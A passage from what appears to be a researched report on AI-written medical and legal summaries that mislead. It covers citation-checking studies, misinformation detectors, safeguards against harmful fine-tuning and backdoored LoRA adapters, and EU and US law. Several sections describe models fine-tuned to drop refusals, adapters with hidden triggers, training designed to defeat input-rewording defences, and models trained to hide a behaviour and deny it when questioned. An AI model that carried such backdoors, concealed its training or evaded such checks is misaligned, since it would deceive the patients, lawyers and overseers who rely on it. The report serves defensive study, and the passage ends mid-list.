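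*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides 3,396 claims about court decisions, each of which the decision supports, refutes or doesn't mention. Some of the unmentioned claims are ordinary details that would fit the case but don't appear in the decision, such as a judge's name or the length of a sentence. They make a good test because a checker that relied on plausibility would accept them.

### Invented and misused citations

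Citations should be easier to check than summaries, because a case either exists or it doesn't, but invented ones still reach courts. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) combined their own search with other public collections and identified over 1,000 court filings with invented citations, submitted by both lawyers and people representing themselves.

The researchers also asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft the same 92 legal documents. Invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% in early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. All of these had been default models for free users, so the increase may not apply to paid models.

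To test automatic checking, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short legal excerpts. Most came from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and the researchers had planted errors in half of those. The errors ranged from cases that don't exist to real cases cited for something they don't say. Most of the systems could search a free database of court opinions and the web. These are the results for the five strongest set-ups or most useful comparisons:

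| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct | False alarms per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% | 122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 66.9% | 16.9% | 329 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search | 65.0% | 28.9% | 160 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search | 62.8% | 76.1% | 20 |
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 100 |

Access to sources raised GPT-5's detection rate by 26 percentage points. Opus 4.8, the newest model in the test, missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised about a sixth as many false alarms. A court clerk screening hundreds of filings would probably prefer Opus 4.8, while a lawyer checking one important brief might accept GPT-5's extra false alarms to catch more errors. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best systems may now do better. But false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags in everyday use,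 because most filings contain fewer errors than the test excerpts.

How often a check catches an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In the first version of their study, from May 2026, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 with search caught every non-existent case and 97.1% of citations that paired one case's name with another's reference. In the revised version, it caught 83.2% of misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because the free database often lacks official page numbers.

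Missing sources also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that couldn't be found in the free database. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 often looked for other evidence, such as a court document elsewhere on the web that cited the same case. It also found more than ten typing errors lawyers had made in the original briefs.

These checks apply to any summary that cites a case. However, a summary can cite a real case correctly and still misstate who won, as with the Texas death penalty ruling.

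### What models remember without sources

A model without a database has to rely on memory, which is unreliable for legal citations. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, gave 21 models questions based on 1,000 American court opinions and asked for the cases each court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100, and a model trained specifically on legal text did no better than many general ones.

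Fewer than 93% of the answers may have been invented, because a model could name a real and relevant case and get no credit if the court had cited a different one. The more worrying result is that the answers rarely expressed uncertainty. When they did badly on questions that asked for a case or citation, 20 of the 21 models still named a specific one more than 94% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then told three models not to guess. Llama 3.1 8B declined to give a citation 37.3% of the time and Qwen3-14B 30.1%, but Mistral 7B declined only 1.7% of the time. None became noticeably better at giving the right citation. The instruction can reduce false leads, but the reader still needs a source to find the correct case.

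### Judging the text alone

Some detectors classify a text without checking it against a source, using patterns in wording that distinguish false texts from accurate ones in their training data. This can work for social media posts, where a false claim about vaccines often repeats a familiar myth or sounds alarmist.

Detectors that read only the text are much less suitable for summaries. "Severe bleeding rose from 5 to 15 per 1,000" and "severe bleeding fell from 15 to 5 per 1,000" are equally fluent and use nearly the same words. Neither a person nor a detector can tell which is true without the trial report. Detection is hard even for ordinary posts. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) tested detectors on Portuguese messages about vaccines. Llama 3.1 8B and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored about 0.74 out of 1 after seeing a few examples.

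Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the efficiency and factual reliability of LoRA for health misinformation detection*, used a LoRA adapter to detect health misinformation. They attached it to a model that classifies text instead of writing it, and trained only 0.1% of the parameters. The detector was right 85.1% of the time, a good result for so little training. Its predictions became less certain for texts longer than 400 tokens. Many medical abstracts would be shorter than that, but a typical Supreme Court syllabus of 750 words would not.

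An accuracy of 85.1% is also less useful when false texts are rare. If 20 of 1,000 summaries are false and the detector is equally accurate on false and honest ones, it would catch about 17 of the false summaries but also flag about 146 honest ones. The real result could easily be worse, because online health misinformation looks quite different from a professional summary with one altered result. DS4AI-UPB warns users that its *deberta-misinfo-lora*, a similar LoRA detector for social media videos, is "not a factual verification system" and may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text.

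MedVAL is a better defensive use of cheap adapters than a text-only detector because its models read the source as well as the output. More training examples might help a text-only detector recognise suspicious wording, but it would still have no trial report to check the summary against.

### Which check catches what

None of these studies tried every kind of check on the same summaries. The comparison below follows mainly from how the checks work:

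| Form of misleading summary | Text alone | Citation look-up | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or authority | Only if it looks suspicious | Invented cases only | Usually | No |
| Altered fact | Only if it looks suspicious | Errors in the citation only | Usually | Only if the check compares details |
| Omission | No | No | No | If the fact is on the list |
| Overgeneralisation | Strong wording only | No | If the check compares scope and certainty | If the missing limits are on the list |
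| Slanted selection | Rarely | No | No | Partly |

A hospital or law firm usually has the source documents, so it can check whether they support a summary's claims and whether the summary covers their important points before anyone relies on it. Someone who deliberately publishes false summaries could run the same checks privately and rewrite each summary until it passes.

A reader without the source is in a far weaker position. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explain that a database look-up can reveal a non-existent case or a mismatched name, but finding a misquotation or a misrepresented ruling requires the opinion itself. A deceiver can therefore pass the look-up by citing a real case and misdescribing it. A patient faces the same problem with a summary of a trial report behind a paywall. They might be able to confirm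 that the trial exists and read its abstract, but the abstract could omit the same side effect as the summary.

Failing to find a source doesn't prove that a summary is false either, as the 132 genuine citations show. American court opinions are public, but no free service has all of them, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search. Canada's free database, CanLII, covers most court decisions, so even a person without a lawyer can usually look up a cited case. But CanLII doesn't allow automated access by AI agents, so that person has to check the case by hand.

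## Safeguards on models and adapters

A reader without the source document depends on someone else to stop a harmful adapter. Developers can act before they release a model, companies that host fine-tuning can act during training, websites where people share adapters can inspect them, and a hospital or law firm can monitor the adapter it uses. Researchers built most of these safeguards against weapons, cyberattacks or hidden triggers, so their test results are only indirect evidence of how well they would stop false summaries.

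### Tests before release

A developer can find out what harmful fine-tuning would do to a model by trying it before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with the open-weight model gpt-oss and reported it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

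Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests held up. On the main biology tests, the altered model beat OpenAI's o3 on one by a single point and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The altered model also did little or no better than other open-weight models on most of these tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released it.

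A developer could use the same design to test the Munich warning. It would train its model on misleading summaries, measure how often the chosen falsehood appears in summaries of new documents, and compare that rate with a prompted model's. The computing would cost a few dollars rather than a million. Wallace and colleagues tested only biology and cybersecurity, so their results are not evidence about misinformation.

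Tests like this can inform a decision about direct misuse or tampering, but they don't prevent either after release, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The near-zero refusal rate also means that an open-weight model's refusals stop only people who don't bother to remove them.

### Removing knowledge from a model

Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. A milder filter had a small classifier review some of these documents first. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

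The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. People can usually undo safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make such knowledge even harder to restore. They tested their method on medicine because small models can learn a measurable amount of it, not because they wanted models to be ignorant of it. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text it took to bring the model's predictions of medical papers back to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data.

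These are the results for their largest model, which has about one billion weights. "Added loss" compares each protected model with an unfiltered one before any attempt to restore the knowledge. A higher number means the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to test questions.

| Protection | Tokens needed to restore | Added loss: medicine | Added loss: biology | Added loss: general |
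|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after pre-training | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine throughout | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, but two million tokens is still very little text. A thousand articles as long as those in the Munich medical test set would contain about six million. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to 20 in the largest, so it might be greater in an eight-billion-weight model. Some damage also lasted longer than the token count suggests, since even after the longest attempt to restore its knowledge, the suppressed model did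 worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

### Why this suits weapons better than medicine or law

Removing medical and legal knowledge from a model would make it less useful to honest people and probably make its honest errors more common, because doctors, patients, lawyers and tenants need the same knowledge that a deceiver would use. For example, a model can't warn a patient that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding if that fact has been removed. A general-purpose model can do without instructions for building a biological weapon, because very few people need them.

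Filtering medical material out of the training data also might not prevent false summaries, because a summariser receives the source document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Similarly, a model with little medical knowledge could read a report of the invented stroke trial and write a summary that leaves out the bleeding.

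O'Brien and colleagues blocked this use of supplied text with a technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. In medicine, circuit breaking would also block honest summaries. None of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Misrepresenting a document seems closer to a tendency. Any model that can write "severe bleeding rose from 5 to 15 per 1,000" can also write that it fell from 15 to 5.

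The cost of training data also differs. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good examples will slow attackers, since the collection of biology texts and tests behind their experiments reportedly cost more than $200,000. But court judgments and medical papers are public, and a language model can write false summaries of them. In the study of harmful medical recommendations, a model wrote all the harmful answers.

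*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a possible compromise. During training, the developer concentrates sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model's weights. It can then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. Hospitals and law firms might qualify for the complete version, but patients and tenants would probably have to use the weaker one. Someone who wanted to deceive people could still give the weaker model a document and have it misrepresent the contents.

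Data filtering may therefore limit direct misuse and tampering when the harm depends on rare knowledge, but it does little to stop either from producing false medical or legal summaries.

### Screening by hosted services

A customer who fine-tunes a model on a company's servers has to upload the training examples, so the company can inspect them. Microsoft screens this data automatically on Azure and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can use it.

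OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories that the company checks after training, including hate, violence, propaganda and instructions for self-harm. OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. None of the categories covers factual accuracy or faithfulness to a source document. One covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies, which might catch some dangerous medical recommendations. But a false summary of a trial needn't give any advice, and it would contain nothing hateful or violent.

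Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4 on harmful medical answers through Azure and obtained working models, so any checks Microsoft had at the time did not stop them. Better content filters may not be enough. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset can look completely innocuous, and that the resulting model can seem harmless in tests but misbehave under conditions only the attacker knows.

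Summaries should be easier to screen than most training data because each example contains both the source document and the summary. Before training, a hosting company could compare the two, using the checks for unsupported statements and missing key points that people already use on finished summaries. This could catch crude attempts at direct misuse and tampering, and warn honest developers about reference summaries that go beyond their sources. Slanted selection would often get through. OpenAI's published list does not include this kind of comparison.

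OpenAI will also soon have no new fine-tuned models to check. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Customers who want to train another adapter will then have to use a different host or an open-weight model.

Hosted screening doesn't cover downloaded models. The user trains the model on a computer that no hosting company controls, so nobody else sees the training examples or can require a test afterwards. If a developer built a check into its training software, the user could remove it or use different software. This gap matters most for direct misuse, because a propagandist has good reason to avoid supervision and needs only a few dollars' worth of computing.

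Honest developers also have a reason to test their models again after training. In a survey that included its own experiments, Li and colleagues found that training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. They also found that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against an attack at another. A company that screens its training data carefully may still be vulnerable to a tampered adapter it downloads later.

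### Larger weights and reworded inputs

Someone who receives a finished adapter can look for signs of harmful training. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B adapters trained on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the answers were harmful. The adapters' largest weights tended to grow with the share of harmful answers, especially in matrix B, which determines what an adapter adds to the model's output. This may be because pushing a model further from its intended behaviour requires larger changes.

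Yang and colleagues could see this pattern because they had trained harmless adapters in the same way. A clinic that downloads one adapter has no such baseline. If it treated large weights as proof of tampering, it could reject a harmless adapter, because harmless adapters vary widely in the size of their weights. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, used a different measure of size on four public adapters for the same Llama model and got 1.1 for a general language adapter, 1.6 for a medical one, 1.7 for a programming one and 16.6 for a mathematics one.

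Yang and colleagues also tried to repair a harmful model by shrinking the adapter's weights, using a formula meant to reduce the largest ones most. This worked best on recommendations for unnecessary X-rays, but even there the attack succeeded 72% of the time, down from 100%. It helped less on the tasks that harmful training had affected most easily.

Their other defence was to have GPT-4o reword the input before the model answered. The table shows the average change in the attack's success rate, in percentage points:

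| Attack | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | −33.4 | −5.7 |
| Harmful training | −42.7 | −16.9 |
| Harmful training that anticipated rewording | −10.5 | +1.1 |

Rewording helped GPT-4o much more than Llama, perhaps because GPT-4o had done the rewording itself. Most of the benefit disappeared when the harmful training was designed to get around this defence, so rewording isn't dependable. Yang and colleagues suggest that users could also reword a request and check whether the answers agree. This might expose a tampered model that reacts to particular wording, but an adapter that always omits severe bleeding would pass because its summaries would agree.

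The paper also reports the puzzling result that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at distinguishing clean answers from harmful ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right about half the time. If GPT-4's true accuracy were below 1%, it would be telling the answers apart almost perfectly but swapping the labels, so reversing its verdicts would produce an excellent detector.

Yang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the figure, but it may cover only the harmful answers. Suppose GPT-4 judged 100 clean and 100 harmful answers and labeled all of them clean. Its accuracy would be 50% overall but 0% on the harmful answers. If the figure does cover only harmful answers, GPT-4 wasn't worse than guessing overall, but it detected almost none of the harmful answers.

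### Detecting hidden triggers from the weights

Newer detectors look for patterns in an adapter's weights, not just their size. Most search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 adapters, some with backdoors and some without, and trained a classifier to distinguish them. The classifier was at least 99% accurate in most tests and could recognise some kinds of attack absent from its training data. A repair method that blends altered weights with clean ones cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2%.

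In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) checked adapters for backdoors using only 20 statistics per adapter. They focused on whether a single pattern dominates the adapter's change to the model, as it might if the adapter mainly links one trigger to one response. For each of three small models, their detector correctly classified 50 harmless adapters and 50 with backdoors.

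A perfect score on only 50 harmless adapters is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing adapters, already had more than 10,000 of them in January 2024. If nearly all were harmless, a 6% rate would mean about 600 false alarms. The researchers also used simple triggers and assumed attackers would not try to evade the detector.

One difficulty for such detectors is that different numbers can describe the same adapter. If M is any invertible square matrix with r rows, then:

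BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

The matrices BM and M⁻¹A look different from B and A but change the model in exactly the same way. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form before analysing it. The method could predict some of an adapter's attributes and its performance from this form.

A detector for harmful adapters can fail badly on adapters made by an unfamiliar method. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained a detector to recognise adapters that made a small Llama model more harmful or less helpful. It made no mistakes on 11 new adapters. But it rated every adapter made by a second method as less suspicious than every adapter made by the first, even though the second method's adapters left the model unable to write coherent text. Paul also found that the size of the weights did not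 reveal the aim of the training. This was a small study by one researcher.

These detectors cover only tampering. An adapter trained to write false summaries might have no trigger, because it could distort every trial report it receives. Its training would also look much like honest training on summaries. None of these studies tested whether the weights would reveal the difference.

### Looking for changes in behaviour

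An inspector who has the original model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave both models ordinary web text and compared their internal activations over the first few words. They converted the average difference into related words and also amplified it while the fine-tuned model wrote. The generated text often resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the web text was unrelated to that data.

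The 33 models in this study included two trained on bad medical advice. An AI investigator that could see the traces was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as one that could only question the models. It was also over 30 times better at finding specific details. In one case, it worked out that a model had learned to promote risky investments.

Adapters suit this method because the recipient normally knows which model they belong to. But the trace mostly disappears when the training data is more varied. A medical summariser should show traces of medicine whether its training summaries were honest or not. The investment example suggests that a strong bias might also show up, but a habit of leaving out side effects could be much harder to detect.

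In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI investigator can uncover hidden behaviour. They used rank-64 LoRA adapters, the same rank as the Munich team's, to give each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its trained behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time. Success rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. With this tool, the investigator found more than 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on examples of it. Examples are the more natural way to train a summariser.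 Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger investigator might do better.

A hospital has one advantage over this investigator because it knows what kind of fault to look for. It can test the adapter on trial reports whose key results it already knows and check the summaries. This tests for honest errors as well as tampering, and it would quickly reveal an adapter that omits every serious side effect.

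An adapter that protects only one drug could escape detection. If that drug appears in 1% of trial reports, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not including it.

### Signatures and hub policies

Users can also judge an adapter by where it came from. Yang and colleagues advise using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends several ways to support this, including:

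- **hashes**, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it
- **digital signatures**, which confirm who published the file
- **security cards**, which describe the training data, known limitations and intended use

A signature can stop someone from secretly replacing a hospital's adapter with a tampered one. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the adapter writes accurate summaries, so it prevents only some kinds of tampering and doesn't prevent direct misuse.

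Even basic labels are often wrong. Aharon and colleagues checked a random sample of 80 public adapters to see whether each belonged to the model version its publisher named and whether it changed the model by more than a trivial amount. Only 7.5% passed both tests. One adapter labelled for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. A combination of adapters that included it lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for a combination that had passed the tests. The researchers attribute nearly all of the difference to the mislabelled adapter.

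A clinic could make the same mistake without anyone trying to deceive it. These tests protect mainly against such honest errors, and Aharon and colleagues point out that a harmful adapter can pass both.

Websites that host adapters can add their own checks. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites Hugging Face's documentation of security scanning by an outside company, Protect AI. Such scans mainly look for malicious code and unsafe files. An adapter that makes a model write false summaries can be an ordinary file of numbers with neither of these, so it can pass the scans.

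Researchers have gone further with adapters for image models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a way to screen adapters from their weights, without generating any images, to find those trained on child sexual abuse material. The researchers propose using it alongside other moderation methods, such as checking an adapter's description and comparing images with known ones. The target is clear because the training material itself is illegal.

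A website would find it much harder to write a rule about misleading summaries. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) argues that whether an adapter is harmful depends partly on how people are likely to use it. An adapter that writes one-sided summaries of judgments could mislead the public, but it could also help a defence lawyer prepare for a hearing. An adapter that inserts medical errors could produce test material for programs that check summaries. A website could require publishers to disclose what an adapter is for, but a dishonest publisher would call it an accurate summariser.

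Removing a harmful adapter can still protect people who would have downloaded it in good faith. It does less to prevent direct misuse, because someone who trains an adapter at home doesn't need to upload it.

### Monitoring an adapter in use

Some defences work while the adapter is running. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the signals that matrix A produces, which measure how strongly the input matches each of the adapter's patterns. A sharp spike in a few patterns may indicate a hidden trigger, so the program rejects the input. By default, it monitors only 5% of the places where the adapter connects to the model, or about six of the 128 in an adapter like the Munich team's. This can detect tampering that relies on a trigger, but an adapter that distorts every summary might never produce an unusual spike.

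OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends automatic moderation and human oversight. Moderation tools screen for unsafe content such as threats or instructions for self-harm, so they are poorly suited to catching a polite summary with one result reversed. Yang and colleagues recommend making every prompt visible to users, but this wouldn't reveal a tampered adapter.

A human reviewer who compares the summary with its source can catch both tampering and honest error, but can't prevent direct misuse, where the person running the adapter wants the summary to be false.

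## Laws, courts and professional duties

Lawyers and doctors who rely on an AI summary are usually responsible for checking it. The person who trained the adapter behind it has few legal duties in Europe or the United States, and a website that only hosts the adapter has even fewer. Most of the new AI rules deal with telling people that a machine wrote a text, not with whether the text is true.

### The European compute test

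The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fines became possible a year later.

Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can also become a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used for the original training.

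Adapters don't come close. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and Llama 3 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens. That gives:

- original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- one-third threshold: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- five passes through 1,000 examples of 4,000 tokens: 6 × 8 billion × 20 million = 9.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold is 250,000 times the compute used by the fine-tuning job. Even 84 jobs of that size, one for each of the Munich team's adapters, would use about one three-thousandth of the threshold. The gap is wider for LoRA, which skips almost a third of the computation. At the autumn 2026 median price for an H100, a LoRA run large enough to reach the threshold would cost around $750,000.

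If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is a third of 10²³ operations, about 35,000 times the number in the example. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

The amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to the danger of its false summaries. Yang and colleagues trained their harmful medical models on the same number of examples as their normal ones, so a compute threshold would treat the two alike. A modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document the changes and the new training data and address copyright, but none of these duties requires accurate output. Only providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for and reduce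 serious harm.

If someone uploads a general-purpose model to an online repository, the Commission treats the uploader as the provider. The website that hosts the model is not normally its provider.

### European labels for AI summaries

Article 50 of the Act has no compute threshold and applies to AI systems, meaning finished tools such as chatbots and summarisers. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it retrains an existing one and puts it into service under its own name. A legal publisher, or a hospital that builds a summariser for its own staff, could therefore take on a provider's duties under Article 50 with an adapter that cost $6 to train.

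The provider must mark the system's output in a machine-readable form and make available a way to detect the mark. AI-written summaries must be marked, but transcripts and grammar corrections are exempt because they don't change the meaning. Strictly technical output that stays within an organisation is also exempt, though a clinical summary may not count as strictly technical.

Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system, have a separate duty. They must visibly label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, including public health and the administration of justice. A news website would need to label an AI summary of a court ruling, but a law firm could send the same summary to one client without a label, because it hasn't published it. A summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it wouldn't need a label either.

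Publishers can leave out the label if someone reviews the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar or having a second AI system do the review isn't enough. This is the closest Article 50 comes to requiring accuracy, but a publisher can avoid the fact-check by adding the label. A false summary with a correct label complies with the article, although it might break other laws.

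These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, a package of amendments gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Breaking the marking rule can now cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

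The same amendments delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which deal with accuracy directly. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), most of these rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, they will apply from August 2028. The high-risk category includes tools that help courts research and interpret facts and law, so it could cover a summariser used by a judge, but generally not one used by a law firm.

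Labels do little against direct misuse. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity don't have to label anything, and the Commission gives posting deepfakes on social media as an example of such use. Someone who publishes false trial summaries for a living isn't exempt, but is unlikely to label them. A clinic using a tampered model already knows that AI wrote the summary, so a mark saying so wouldn't help. Labels may make readers less trusting, as they seemed to in the British experiments on legal advice, but readers can't use them to tell which answers are wrong.

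Platforms that only distribute other people's AI text are not deployers, and the European Commission merely encourages them to preserve labels. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, they must process reports of illegal content, but a misleading account of a drug trial is not necessarily illegal. The largest platforms must also assess risks such as disinformation.

### California's health rules

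California's rules go further than labelling in some ways, but they mostly bind the clinics that use AI. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must disclose this and explain how to contact a person. The California Legislature (2024) exempted messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, and the law doesn't cover appointment reminders or bills. According to the National Law Review, clinics that break the rule risk fines and action against their licences, and physicians risk disciplinary action.

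The exemption relies on reviewers to catch errors. They often do, but in the small study of emergency discharge notes, one of six physicians left a fabricated mention of a splint in the final text. AB 3030 also doesn't apply when a patient pastes a test result into a chatbot, or when a website publishes a false summary of a vaccine trial, because neither involves a clinic writing to a patient.

AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, applies to people who develop AI systems as well as those who deploy them. Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025) describes it as a ban on AI advertising or functions that falsely suggest a licensed professional is behind the system. Licensing boards enforce the ban, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. A company could therefore be liable if its adapter signed summaries "M.D.",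 but probably not if the adapter misreported trial results in a convincing medical style without claiming a licence.

The governor signed a third law, AB 1979, on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, written after lawmakers passed the bill, describes a ban, starting January 1, 2027, on clinics using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

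An April version of the bill expressly allowed AI to handle documentation that doesn't involve professional judgement, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026). Summaries are hard to classify under such a rule. Copying a blood pressure reading into a form needs no professional judgement, but deciding which of 50 findings to leave out of a patient's summary arguably does. A July version would instead have required clinics to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informed their care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). An omission that a clinician doesn't notice can undermine that judgement even when the clinician is free to disagree with the summary.

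### Federal law in the United States

Whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a medical summariser depends on its intended use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exclusion for decision support covers software only if it is for health professionals rather than patients, does not analyse medical images, and lets the professional independently review the basis for any recommendation. A tool that links each statement to the patient's notes meets the last condition better than one that offers an unexplained conclusion.

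The exclusion relies on the professional being able to check the software's reasoning, which is easier for an unsupported statement than for an omission.

No federal statute currently overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes several attempts to limit them by other means. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC lacks that power. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker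 one based on notices, before any court had ruled on the original.

Congress is considering a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a draft proposed overriding state laws for three years. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still make rules for organisations that deploy or use AI. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, now also wants to preserve state laws that are more protective than the bill.

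In that form, the bill would probably not affect AB 3030 and AB 1979 because they apply to clinics. AB 489 also applies to developers, but its ban on posing as a doctor falls outside the three areas. The bill could have more effect on a future state law that required people who train medical adapters to have them audited. That would depend partly on whether courts counted someone who trains an adapter as a developer.

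### Penalties for invented authorities

American courts already use existing rules to punish lawyers who file AI-generated falsehoods. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. This duty applies whether the lawyer used a chatbot, an untampered adapter or a tampered one.

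In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for relying on invented court decisions. Some later penalties have been higher. In *Mid Central Operating Engineers v. HoosierVac* (2025), a magistrate judge recommended $15,000 for a lawyer whose briefs cited non-existent cases, and the district judge imposed $6,000. Liu and colleagues quote the magistrate judge's statement in the recommendation that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

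Two other cases from 2025 are more revealing because the false material got past people who should have been able to spot it:

- **Noland v. Land of the Free.** A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented. The court refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted it to the problem.
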